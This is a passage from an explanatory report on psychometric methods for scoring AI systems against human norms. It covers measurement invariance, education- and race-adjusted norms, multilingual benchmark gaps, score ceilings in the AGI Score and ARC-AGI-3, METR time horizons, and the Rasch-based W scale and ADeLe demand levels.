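Differences in average score between countries may come from the questions instead of people's abilities. Suppose adults in two countries are equally good at a 20-question reasoning test and normally have an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. The translation used in the second country makes four questions confusing, which lowers the chance on those to 50%. Adults there average 16 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.5 = 14.8, while adults in the first country average 16. With an SD of 3, the translation lowers the second country's average by 0.4 SD, or 6 IQ points, which puts a typical person there at the 34th percentile on the first country's norms.

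The test lacks measurement invariance, because people of equal ability from different groups don't have the same chance on each question. To check for it in a battery of several tests, psychologists use a model in which each result depends on an underlying ability:

result = a + b × ability + chance error

Here a is the result of a person of average ability and b is the effect of ability on the result. Researchers fit the model to both groups in steps, first checking that the same tests measure the same abilities in each. They then require b to be equal in both groups, then a, and finally the spread of the chance error. If the model fits much worse after one of these steps, the groups differ in that respect. To compare group averages, researchers need a and b to be equal, which is called scalar invariance. If the spread of the errors is also equal, the test has strict invariance.

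For individual questions, they can use a simpler method. They match people from the two countries who have the same total score and compare how often each group gets a given question right. In the invented test, the four confusing questions would stand out.

The children's Wechsler test, the WISC-V, passed the strictest form of this check when researchers compared its national samples from France, Spain and the United States. A French child and an American child with the same abilities should therefore get about the same results on its subtests. All three countries are Western and have long had compulsory schooling, so we can't infer from this how the test would work in India.

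Invariance checks can also miss a problem that affects every question equally. If translation makes all the questions harder to the same degree, no question stands out, and the lower scores look like lower ability. Picture puzzles such as Raven's matrices, long recommended as fair to every culture, don't solve this either. Drawings on a page still favour people who have had practice with diagrams, and most people get that practice at school. Romero and colleagues conclude that all attempts at "culture-free" tests basically failed.

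Researchers can't run this check on one AI system, because it needs a group whose scores vary. They can analyse a collection of AI models, but Romero and colleagues warn that such a collection is a volatile reference point, since developers keep adding better models. They also cite evidence that people and AI models tend to make mistakes on the same questions when researchers have a good measure of difficulty, such as for addition and anagrams. This supports putting people and systems on one scale of difficulty. It is weaker evidence than invariance, because a system could make more mistakes on harder questions, as people do, and still have a different chance of answering each question correctly than an equally able person.

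### Adjusted norms

Even when a test is fair, a tester may want to compare someone only with people of a similar background. Suppose that university graduates average 50 on a memory test and people who left school at 14 average 40, both with an SD of 10. A raw score of 45 is half an SD below the graduates' average, at the 31st percentile, and half an SD above the early leavers' average, at the 69th. In a population with equal numbers of both groups, 45 is the average score.

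Which percentile is useful depends on the question. A doctor who suspects dementia wants to know whether the patient has lost ability, and a score of 45 is more worrying in a retired professor than in someone who left school at 14. An employer who needs a worker with a good memory should look at the score itself, because the job is equally demanding for both.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses impairment at 1.5 SD below the average for the patient's educational group, and this cutoff is 35 for graduates and 25 for people who left school early. A person who scores 30 would count as impaired under the graduate norms but not under the early leavers' norms. Adjusting for education protects healthy early leavers from a wrong diagnosis, but it also makes doctors more likely to miss impairment in early leavers who have it.

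A dispute of this kind arose over the National Football League's concussion settlement, which paid retired players whose test results showed dementia or a serious decline. Examiners commonly used norms that adjusted for race as well as age, sex and education. The norms for Black adults had lower averages, so a Black player had to score lower than a white player to qualify for the same payment. Two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. The league promised in 2021 to end the practice, and in 2022 a federal judge approved a new scoring method and allowed players to have earlier results rescored.

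Neuropsychologists had developed separate norms for Black patients partly to avoid diagnosing healthy ones with brain damage, since many had attended worse schools. The objection is that race is a very crude proxy for schooling. A Black player with an excellent education got the same adjustment as one with a poor education, and a white player from a bad school got none. Adjusting for years of schooling is better, though it treats a year at a bad school as equal to a year at a good one. The best way to measure a player's decline would be to compare his results with his own from before his career, if anyone had tested him then.

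### Which norms an AI system should face

The reasons for adjusting a person's norms don't apply to an AI system, because it has no schooling, age or home culture and nobody is asking whether it has lost abilities it once had. If a model trained mainly on English text does badly in Telugu, a score meant to describe what it can do shouldn't be adjusted to allow for its training, because a user who writes in Telugu gets the same poor answers whatever the cause. Comparing the model to a person who went to school in English could still help its developer find the cause of the weakness.

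The norms, like the reference group, should depend on the claim. If a hospital in Costa Rica wants to know whether a system understands patients' letters as well as the hospital's staff do, it needs results from Costa Ricans who read Spanish, whatever language most of the system's training text was in.

### AI scores in different languages

Several recent studies have found that a model's results differ greatly with the language of the test, though some of the differences come from the tests themselves.

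*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) compared models on one task in several languages. Every model got more than 90% right in English. In French, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 15.2% and GPT-5's by 17.6%, sometimes more than in Swahili or Telugu, for which models have far less training text. It would be strange for GPT-5 to have this much trouble with French. Models from different companies also did badly in the same languages, and they all did quite well in Russian. This pattern suggests a problem with the French questions or the grading, and the paper's subtitle lists translation errors and evaluation details as sources of skewed results.

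A fault like this could make a system miss a pass mark in the AGI Score. The pass mark for arithmetic, worth 2% of the score, is more than 95% on a set of word problems. A system that scores 97% in English and loses 17.6% of that in French would get about 80%, and would fail because of the translation. Norms offer some protection, provided that French people answer the same French questions. If 15% of those questions have a wrong official answer, the system falls from 97% to about 82%, but a person who would have got 80% falls to 68%, so the system still outranks her. The protection is only partial, because people may be better or worse than a model at guessing what a badly translated question meant.

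Other gaps are harder to attribute to translation. *M4-RAG* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images, sometimes with a document containing the relevant facts. Results usually fell by only 1% to 2% when the instructions were in another widely used language instead of English, but fell more in languages with little training text. When the document was also in a language with little training text, the drops were much larger, up to 32.4% for Qwen2.5-VL 32B. The models were worse at using documents in the local language, even when the question was about local culture.

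How well a model answers questions about a country can also depend on the language of the question. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tested eight models in seven languages with 49,280 questions about the geography, culture and history of nine countries. Models often answered questions about a culture better in English than in that culture's main language. A person who grew up in the country would normally show the opposite pattern. Models did better in Western languages, but not always on questions about Western countries, so American content doesn't necessarily make a test easier for them.

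These questions were the same in every language. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions written from local sources, so that a model can't rely on what it knows in English. The team collected 1,064 questions in 11 language groups and ran 21 leading models five times each. Models that did well in many languages often did much worse on local culture. The paper uses the term "Illusion of Cultural Alignment" for the belief that a model that speaks a language must understand its culture.

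A good multilingual score can also come mostly from skill in English. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) examined three open-source models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3, each with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Results on multilingual tests closely tracked results on English tests of the same skill, and the models mostly reasoned in English even when they answered in another language. The thinking versions did much better on the tests, but users' ratings of the models' multilingual answers did not follow the same pattern. Translating the AGI Score's mathematics questions into Hindi could show how well a system does mathematics, but very little about how well it writes Hindi.

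A single AGI Score therefore applies only to the language and cultural content of its questions. Hendrycks and colleagues' two published results, 27% and 57%, come from tests given mainly in English with a good deal of American content. They don't show how the same systems would do on an equally demanding French or Indonesian version, which nobody has built.

Requiring full marks in every major language would set a standard that no well-educated adult could meet. Hendrycks and colleagues rejected this sort of standard when they excluded the combined knowledge of all educated people. A test could instead be given only in English, since a person can be tested only in her own language and still count as intelligent. That is reasonable for testing general intelligence, and a good result would support the claim that a system matches a well-educated English-speaking adult. It wouldn't show that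 the system will serve a Telugu speaker as well as an educated neighbour would. Showing that would require writing questions in Telugu, finding out how educated Telugu speakers answer them, and reporting the system's result separately.

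## Scoring performance above the human range

A system may serve a Telugu speaker worse than an educated neighbour would and still do mathematics better than anyone in the neighbourhood. When a system outperforms everyone in its reference group, both kinds of score reach a ceiling, above which the test or scoring rule no longer separates better from worse performance.

### Full marks in the AGI Score

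Hendrycks and colleagues call GPT-5's mathematical capabilities "exceptional" and give them 10%. A system that barely met the standard in each of the five branches of mathematics would earn the same 10%, as would one that proved theorems no mathematician had proved. The standard in algebra and geometry is problems at the level of MathCounts, a competition for American pupils aged about 11 to 14. In probability, it is undergraduate calculations.

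General Knowledge also has deliberate caps. Science, social science and history each count only two subjects, so a system with top grades in all twelve subjects gets 6%, the same as one with top grades in two subjects from each area.

These ceilings already affect GPT-5. It has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, so a successor could become far better at all three and gain only one point. Ceilings can also hide progress in a domain where models are weak overall. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earn the full 2 points for textual working memory, because the questions use short sequences, such as a list of four words. GPT-5 can keep track of much longer texts than GPT-4, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this gain appears under reading comprehension, where GPT-5 scores one point higher.

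### Arguments for and against a cap

Without a cap on each domain's score, strength in one domain could make up for a lack of ability in another. If Hendrycks and colleagues set no limit on points for mathematics, and GPT-5 scored 53% there instead of 10%, its total would be 100%. It would then count as an AGI by their definition, even though it still couldn't remember a conversation from the day before.

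Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about "capability contortions", in which people use a model's strong ability to make up for a weak one. Their main example is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Programmers paste an entire codebase into the window every time because the model can't learn it once and remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this expensive and expect it to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. On that view, points for a larger window shouldn't make up for a lack of memory.

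The cap also suits the AGI Score's purpose, which is to measure whether a system covers the range of abilities of one educated adult, so a system that exceeds the required level in mathematics should score no higher there than one that just meets it.

A cap doesn't prevent all compensation, because below the ceiling a point in one domain still replaces a point in any other. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati deals with this by changing the average. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain results, he calculates

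AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

The generalized mean with p = 1 is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten results. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which one very low result pulls almost to zero. Fourati averages the generalized mean over all values of p from −1 to 1. For GPT-5, his ordinary mean is 58%, one point above the published total, and his own measure is 24%. For GPT-4, the ordinary mean is 27% and his measure is 7%.

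GPT-5 scored zero for Long-Term Memory Storage, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny constant, but the resulting mean of 16% depends on the constant's size. A constant a million times smaller would give 4%. His measure is a good warning about uneven profiles, but the exact figure isn't very informative. It also keeps the 100% cap on each domain.

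The argument against capping scores is that a cap hides any growth or danger above it. Hendrycks and colleagues address some dangers separately from the score by defining other kinds of AI, which may arrive before or after AGI. A "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and a "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure such as energy grids. A system could have either ability with an AGI Score well below 100%. At 100%, the score would not distinguish an AGI from what they call a superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain.

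The ten domain scores are capped in the same way, so publishing them separately shows only where an AI system falls short. A capped total is a sensible measure of how much of the human range a system covers, provided that scorers also publish results above the cap, in whatever units the tests use.

### Percentiles and extended IQs

Percentile ranks have no pass mark, but they separate very high scores poorly. On a normal curve, moving from the mean to 1 SD above it gains 34 percentile points. Moving from 2 SD to 3 SD gains only 2, and all scores above 3 SD fall within the last 0.13 of a point. The highest profile that Burnell and colleagues describe, the 99th percentile in every faculty, therefore covers systems of very different ability. Superhuman, the top level in Morris and colleagues' scheme, does too, because it includes any system that outperforms everyone, whatever the margin.

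The size of the sample also limits how high a percentile the scorer can claim. Suppose a system outperforms all 2,000 people who took a test. If 0.15% of the population could beat it, a random sample of 2,000 would include none of them 5% of the time. The scorer can therefore be reasonably sure only that the system is above the 99.85th percentile, whether it narrowly beat the best person or scored ten times as high.

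Standard scores can distinguish very high performances, such as 4 SD and 8 SD above the mean, but only if the test has enough hard questions. On the invented 50-question test from the start of this report, adults averaged 34 with an SD of 6, so a perfect score is 2.67 SD above the mean, an IQ of 140. An IQ of 160 would require 58 correct answers, so this test can't measure it.

Norm-based scores also require people to compare with. An IQ of 160 is four SDs above the mean, a level that about one person in 31,600 reaches. A norm sample of 2,000 would be expected to include 0.06 such people, and a single age band of 180 people in the WAIS-5 sample about 0.006. A publisher would need to test about 316,000 people to expect ten. Publishers instead fit a smooth curve to the scores they have and extend it upwards. Scores at the top of the scale therefore depend on the curve keeping its shape where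 there is almost nobody to check it against.

Test publishers limit how high scores can go. Pearson normally caps the Full-Scale IQ on its Wechsler tests at 160. For the children's version, it has issued extended norms up to 210 for those who reach or come near the maximum on several subtests. These norms give credit for correct answers beyond the number that earns the usual maximum. The Stanford-Binet also has an extended IQ for results above 160.

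Extended scores can help a school tell very able children apart, but they can't give a child's rank in a population. On a normal curve, an IQ of 210 would occur once in about 9 trillion people, more than a thousand times the number alive. The score means only that the child answered more hard questions than the ordinary tables can record. An AI system's extended IQ would mean the same, with the further problem that the publisher fitted the curve to human scores.

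### Counting moves on ARC-AGI-3

A scorer can also count how much a system uses to solve a problem, such as time or attempts. ARC-AGI-3, the set of game-like environments without instructions, uses moves. Each turn that affects the game counts as one, while thinking and internal tool calls are free. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rule for each level that a system completes:

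level score = (human moves ÷ system's moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human figure is the number of moves taken by the median player who finished the level, or the higher count if two players are in the middle. When that figure is 10 moves, a system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, the score squares the ratio of human moves to system moves because half marks for twice the moves would be too generous.

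The paper's printed equation applies the limit before squaring, which would allow scores up to 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that helps models play these games, follows the official scorer in applying the limit after squaring.

The limit prevents a trick on one level from inflating the score for a whole game. If people need 20 moves and a system finds a trick that takes 2, its level score without a limit would be 10,000%. In a five-level game, the first level makes up one fifteenth of the score and the last level five fifteenths. Using that trick on the first level would give the system 667% for the game, even if it got no further.

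The score for a whole game is also capped. A system that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, and no game can score more than 100%. The extra 15% on a level can therefore only make up for a weak level in the same game. For example, a system that scores 115% on the first four levels still gets 100% if it needs about 20% more moves than the median player on the fifth.

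In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user complains that these rules prevent anyone from measuring superhuman performance and make the result "close to a binary metric" of whether a system matches the best human. The user is right about superhuman performance but exaggerates the rest, because the comparison is now with the median finisher and systems get intermediate scores.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and compressing long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not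 the model* points out that news reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model tested with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between the two models' Standard harness scores, 62.7% and 7.8%.

In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But with the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the median human finisher on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On a level where a system saves exactly 51.7%, the uncapped formula would give (1 ÷ 0.483)² = 4.29, or 429%. The official score for that level is capped at 115%, so readers know about the margin only because ARC Prize published the move counts separately. A successor that needed half as many moves as Astra could hardly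 improve on its score of 99.9%.

Removing the limits would allow higher scores, but the length of each level's shortest solution would still restrict them. If the median player needs 25 moves and the shortest solution takes 10, no player can be more than 2.5 times as efficient as the median player.

The result also depends on whether the scorer counts moves or cost. Astra did better than people on moves, but its run at the highest setting cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. That is about 25 times the roughly $13 that ARC Prize paid its human participants for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

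*VISTA* also reports results on another collection of games, AI GameStore, using a simpler scoring method. It divides a system's raw points in each game by the median person's and multiplies by 100, so a system with twice the median person's points scores 200. The score rises with every extra point, but points measure different things in different games. In a game where points accumulate quickly once a player has learned the rules, doubling the score may take very little extra skill.

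### Task length and comparisons between models

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, scores them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to how a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

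Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of tasks that take people one hour, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 10% of 64-hour tasks. Its horizon is eight hours, however quickly it works. If METR required an 80% success rate instead, the horizon on the same curve would be about two hours.

A time horizon has no maximum score, and readers understand hours better than index points. But METR can find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time only if it has enough tasks that the system fails. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Beyond that point, an estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve, as an IQ score of 160 does. Longer tasks would help but are expensive to prepare. Timing three people on each of 100 tasks that take 40 hours would require 12,000 hours of skilled work, about six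 years for one person.

Human hours also can't measure the length of a task that no person could complete in any amount of time. A system that solved such a task would clearly be superhuman, but its time horizon wouldn't change.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, does without people and compares models with one another. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks, using a statistical model that estimates how able each system is and how hard each benchmark is. In a simple model of this kind,

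chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose system A gets 50% on a benchmark and system B gets 73%. The formula puts B one unit above A. System C gets everything right, so this benchmark can't measure how much better it is than B. On a harder benchmark, B gets 12% and C gets 50%, which puts C two units above B and three above A. Epoch can compare A with C through B, without needing one test that suits all three. It can keep extending the scale upwards as long as people keep writing benchmarks hard enough that the best models still make mistakes.

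An index of this kind doesn't need resetting when a better model appears, unlike Krakauer's scale, on which the strongest model always has 100. New results may still shift earlier estimates a little. Using a single number also means treating ability as one thing, so a model that is superb at mathematics and poor with images gets an intermediate score.

The index can show that progress between two models was fast, but showing whether either is above the human range would require people to take the same benchmarks.

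### Abilities with biological limits

Some human limits come from the body and don't apply to computers. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a flash of light because signals take time to travel from the eye through the brain to the hand.

A system earns full marks for reading speed if it matches an average well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest timing how long it takes to start answering a prompt of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need more than five hours to read that much. A system that starts within ten seconds is nearly 2,000 times as fast, and it earns 1% of the AGI Score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have this point, but neither has any for reaction time. GPT-5 handles images and sound slowly, and it may think at length before answering even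 a simple question.

Giving full marks for human-level performance makes sense where people set the pace. A conversation becomes awkward if one side takes several seconds to answer, so average human reaction time is a reasonable requirement for a system that talks with people. Reacting a hundred times faster would add nothing to the conversation, so capping the score at the human level loses no useful information. In automated trading or a cyberattack, where machines compete with machines, the same speed advantage could decide the outcome.

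Digit span is a different case because a language model can copy the digits. If adults average 7 digits with an SD of 1.3, a system that repeats 1,000 has a standard score of 764, or 11,558 on the IQ scale. Capping the score avoids such absurd scores, but full marks would still mean very little.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention a benchmark, Michelangelo, that is much harder than their own tasks because it uses very long sequences. Such tests can distinguish between models, but no unaided person could take them, so a scorer would have to stop using human performance as the reference point. For practical purposes, the scorer can use the requirements of the task instead. For example, a system that takes phone orders of up to 60 items needs to remember 60 items, regardless of how many a person could remember.

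### One system, scored three ways

In this invented example, a system takes tests in ten domains. On each test, the pass mark is 100, people average 80 with a standard deviation of 20, and scores can go far above 100. The system scores 400, 300 and 200 in three domains, 100 in six others and 2 in long-term memory storage.

When each domain score is capped at the pass mark, the AI system gets full marks in nine domains and 2% in memory, for an average of 90.2%. Without the cap, the average is 150.2%. Compared with 1,000 people who took the same tests, the system outperforms everyone in three domains, 84% of them in six, and nobody in memory.

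The table adds two ways its developer might improve it, and a competitor that scores exactly 100 in every domain. The percentiles are for the three strong domains, the other six and memory:

| System | Capped total | Percentiles | Uncapped average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system now | 90.2% | 100, 84, 0 | 150.2% |
| After doubling its three best scores | 90.2% | 100, 84, 0 | 240.2% |
| After raising memory from 2 to 50 | 95.0% | 100, 84, 7 | 155.0% |
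| The competitor | 100% | 84, 84, 84 | 100% |

The uncapped average puts the system well ahead of the competitor, even though only the competitor covers the whole range. A developer who wanted to raise that average would ignore memory, since doubling the best scores adds 90 points and repairing memory adds fewer than 5. Under the capped total, the same developer would work on memory. The percentiles show both the system's weakness and its strengths, but they don't distinguish a domain score of 800 from one of 400.

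The geometric mean, which Fourati uses, reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. The system's uncapped scores have a geometric mean of 93%, below the competitor's 100%. After the developer doubles the three best scores, the mean rises to 114% and the system overtakes the competitor, even though its memory is as poor as before. Without a cap, gains above the human range can therefore make up for a weak ability even in an average that penalizes unevenness.

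The total should therefore stay capped if it is meant to show how much of the human range a system covers. Someone assessing whether the system is dangerous should look at the score of 400 and the tasks behind it. If the domain were computer security, that score could matter more than all the others combined.

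## Putting people, pass marks and AI systems on one scale

School psychologists in the United States have long used tests that give both kinds of score from one set of answers. The Woodcock-Johnson tests, for example, cover reasoning, memory, language and school subjects. The *Woodcock Johnson IV Score Interpretation Chart* from Riverside Insights, the tests' publisher, lists percentile ranks and standard scores alongside an index of how well the person handles particular tasks. Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote the tests, also co-signed the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

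The tests measure the difficulty of questions and the ability of people in the same units. A pass mark, the average adult and an AI system can therefore be placed on one scale, and a scorer can read off the distance between any two.

### The W scale

The scale comes from the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Its formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)), is the formula used to show how the Epoch index can link AI models through different benchmarks.

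Its unit, the logit, gives awkward numbers, since a person one logit above a question has a 73% chance. In 1971 Richard Woodcock and a colleague changed the units so that round gaps give round percentages. Individual Psychometrics' *Relative Proficiency* gives the conversion:

W = 500 + (20 ÷ ln 9) × ability in logits

One logit is therefore about 9.1 W points, and the chance of a correct answer becomes

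chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 9^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 20))

When ability equals difficulty, the power is 9⁰ = 1 and the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A person 10 points above the question has a chance of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 75%, and a person 20 points above has 90%. Someone 10 points below has 25%, and someone 20 points below has 10%. The number 500 is only an anchor, which DeFrancesco (2017), in *Putting the Pieces Together*, describes as roughly the average performance of a ten-year-old.

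A publisher builds the scale by giving the questions to many people and estimating all the difficulties and abilities together. If people at 520 get a question right a quarter of the time, its difficulty is 530. After that, test-takers can answer different questions, such as easy ones for a child and hard ones for an engineer, and still get scores in the same units, which isn't possible with raw scores.

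### From distance to expected success

A W score means little to a parent or a teacher, so the tests also report a Relative Proficiency Index. It predicts a person's success on tasks that the average member of a reference group, usually people of the same age, does with 90% success. Those tasks are 20 points easier than the group's average ability, so the formula is

index = 1 ÷ (1 + 9^(−(ability − group average + 20) ÷ 20))

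A person 10 points below the group is still 10 points above the tasks and will get 75% of them right, for an index of 75/90. A person 20 points below the group is level with the tasks and has an index of 50/90. At 40 points below the group, the index is 10/90.

Riverside Insights' *Describing Abilities Using the Relative Proficiency Index (RPI)* gives the example of Samantha, a fourth-grader with an RPI of 21/90 in matching letters to sounds. That score implies she is about 32 W points below the average for her grade. It also shows her teacher that she will fail about four in five tasks that her classmates find easy. A percentile rank would not show this.

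The index also ignores the spread of the group's scores, which affects percentiles. Suppose two people each score 10 points below their group's average, one in a group with an SD of 10 and the other in a group with an SD of 20. Both have an index of 75/90, but the first is at the 16th percentile and the second at the 31st. When most people are about equally good at something, someone slightly below average can rank very low.

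Riverside's description of the index as criterion-referenced is only partly true, because the reference group determines which tasks the prediction covers. A person with a W score of 510 has an index of 75/90 against adults who average 520, but 53/90 against graduates who average 529.

For someone far above the group, the index is close to its maximum. A person 50 points above has 99.95/90, which barely shows how far ahead she is. Individual Psychometrics suggests asking instead how the average member of the group would do on tasks that this person gets 90% right. The answer is 3.6%. An AI system that has passed the human average in mathematics would be better described this way, because the result keeps falling as the system improves.

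### A pass mark as a point on the scale

Suppose every question on an invented arithmetic test has a difficulty of 510, and adults average 520 with an SD of 15. Graduates average 529 with an SD of 13.5, following the earlier assumption that they are 0.6 SD above other adults and vary slightly less. The scorer sets the pass mark at 80%. Under the Rasch model, an 80% chance of a correct answer requires an ability 20 × ln 4 ÷ ln 9 = 12.6 points above the questions' difficulty, so the pass mark is at 522.6. A system that gets 95% right is at 536.8.

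| | Correct answers | W score | Percentile among adults | Percentile among graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 75% | 520 | 50 | 25 |
| Pass mark | 80% | 523 | 57 | 32 |
| Average graduate | 89% | 529 | 73 | 50 |
| AI system | 95% | 537 | 87 | 72 |

The scorer can now say that the system passes, that about 43% of adults and 68% of graduates would pass too, and that the system outperforms 87% of adults. A critic who thinks the pass mark is too low can see which people would pass.

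The same calculation shows that a percentage alone, such as the 80% that Hendrycks and colleagues require on all five of their visual reasoning tests, is a poor guide to how hard a test is to pass. If the questions on one hypothetical test had a difficulty of 510 and those on another 530, 43% of adults would pass the first and 7% the second. Finding out which of the five tests is hardest requires people's answers to the questions.

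Getting those answers is the main burden, and the scorer also has to equate each set of replacement questions with the old one. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so the scorer adds up the chances of a correct answer on each question instead of using a single gap between ability and difficulty.

### When a machine fails the easy questions

In the Rasch model, if everyone answers the same questions, the ability estimate depends only on how many they get right. This is convenient for human tests but risky for AI systems. Take ten questions, five with a difficulty of 500 and five with 540. A person at 520 has a 90% chance on each easy question and a 10% chance on each hard one, so she should get five right. A system that got all five hard questions right and all five easy ones wrong would also be placed at 520. The Rasch model would then predict that the system has a 90% chance on each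 easy question, even though it got all five wrong.

Test publishers look for answer patterns like this, and when a child produces one they usually suspect carelessness or copying. In an AI system the pattern may be normal, as the leading models' mistakes on Humanity's First Exam suggest. A scale built from human answers describes a system well only if roughly the same questions are hard for the system as for people. This condition is close to measurement invariance, and a scorer has to check it for each system, because a system that makes mistakes in unusual places can get a W score that doesn't predict anything.

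### Grading the questions by what they demand

The Woodcock-Johnson approach needs human answers to every question, and most AI benchmarks have none. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) estimate difficulty from the question itself. Microsoft, whose researchers took part in the work, calls the method ADeLe, short for "AI Evaluation with Demand Levels", in its summary of the same name.

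The method has 18 scales. Eleven measure thinking, such as logical reasoning and attention, five measure knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how much time a competent person would need for it. Each scale has a written rubric with three sample questions per level. The levels run from 0, where the question makes no such demand, to 5 and above. Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings.

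A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, according to a curve fitted to its success rate at each level. The curve uses only questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, got 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but that percentage would fall below 40% if someone filled the benchmark with copies of its level 5 questions. Its ability score would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level wouldn't change.

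Unlike the Epoch index, the result doesn't depend on other models. It also suggests why a system fails. If a question requires level 4 logical reasoning and a system is at level 2, reasoning is the likely cause, whatever the system's other abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that these ratings predicted success on new kinds of task better than the alternatives they tested, which is good evidence that the levels measure something real about how difficult tasks are for models.

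There is much less evidence about people. Zhou and colleagues wanted the levels to mean the same on every scale, so they adopted a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(level − 1) can correctly answer a question at a given level. Everyone should manage level 1, one person in ten level 2 and one in 1,000 level 4. They based the rule on how many people reach each stage of education and how specialised knowledge becomes, then extended it to reasoning, attention and the other scales. They didn't test the rule on people.

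One of their examples doesn't fit the scale. They suggest that the Sally-Anne task might be level 4 for understanding other minds. In this task, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Most five-year-olds get it right, but level 4 is meant for tasks that only one person in 1,000 can do.

The ratings are also less exact than they look. Five members of the team rated 900 question-and-scale pairs, three people to each, and then settled their differences in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than random ratings. With six levels and the usual formula, 0.86 corresponds to a typical gap of roughly 0.9 of a level. That is tolerable for sorting questions by difficulty, but if each level up means ten times fewer people, it changes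 the number of people about eightfold.

Zhou and colleagues also want ratios to be meaningful, so that a level 6 question is twice as demanding as a level 3 question. They interpret this as halving the log-odds of a correct answer whenever the demand doubles. But Llama has a 50% chance of answering correctly at level 4.3, so its log-odds there are zero, and halving them still gives zero. By that rule it would also have a 50% chance at level 8.6, while the fitted curve gives a much lower chance. The levels can be used as an ordered scale with roughly comparable steps, but they don't support claims that one question is twice as demanding as another.

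### Tying the levels to the world's population

Romero and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Zhou's, try to replace the rule of thumb with an estimate of how many people in the world would answer each question correctly. If p is that share, the question's level is

L = −log_B(p)

The base B is the factor by which the share of people who succeed falls with each level. If 5% of people can answer a question, its level at base 10 is −log₁₀(0.05) = 1.3. At base 5.1, the estimate for knowledge, the same question is at level 1.8.

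They also use a variant with an added constant, L = log_B(√B ÷ p), which raises every level by half a step. Together with the original rule of thumb, that makes three meanings for one number at base 10:

| Version | Share of people who can answer a level 3 question |
|---|---|
| L = −log₁₀(p) | 1 in 1,000 |
| With the added constant | 1 in 316 |
| Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb | 1 in 100 |

Anyone who reports that a system has reached level 3 therefore has to state the version, or readers may be wrong by a factor of ten about how rare the ability is.

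Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues started from tests with published human results. PISA tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries, and TIMSS tests pupils in mathematics and science at about ages 10 and 14. ICAR is a free set of reasoning questions, answered online mostly by young people, many of them American students. The UK Biobank gave a two-minute reasoning test to about 168,000 middle-aged and older British adults. Romero and colleagues added 401 questions that 189 people in Britain and the United States had answered.

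Five language models then did the extrapolation. One prompt contains a PISA question about walking speed, the percentage of pupils who solved it (19%) and a description of those pupils. The model has to estimate from this what percentage of the world's population would solve the question, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and other factors.

### How well the extrapolation worked

Since the true world figure is unknown, Romero and colleagues tested the models on a smaller problem whose answer they knew. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or people from one country, and asked it to estimate the rate in the full sample. The models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

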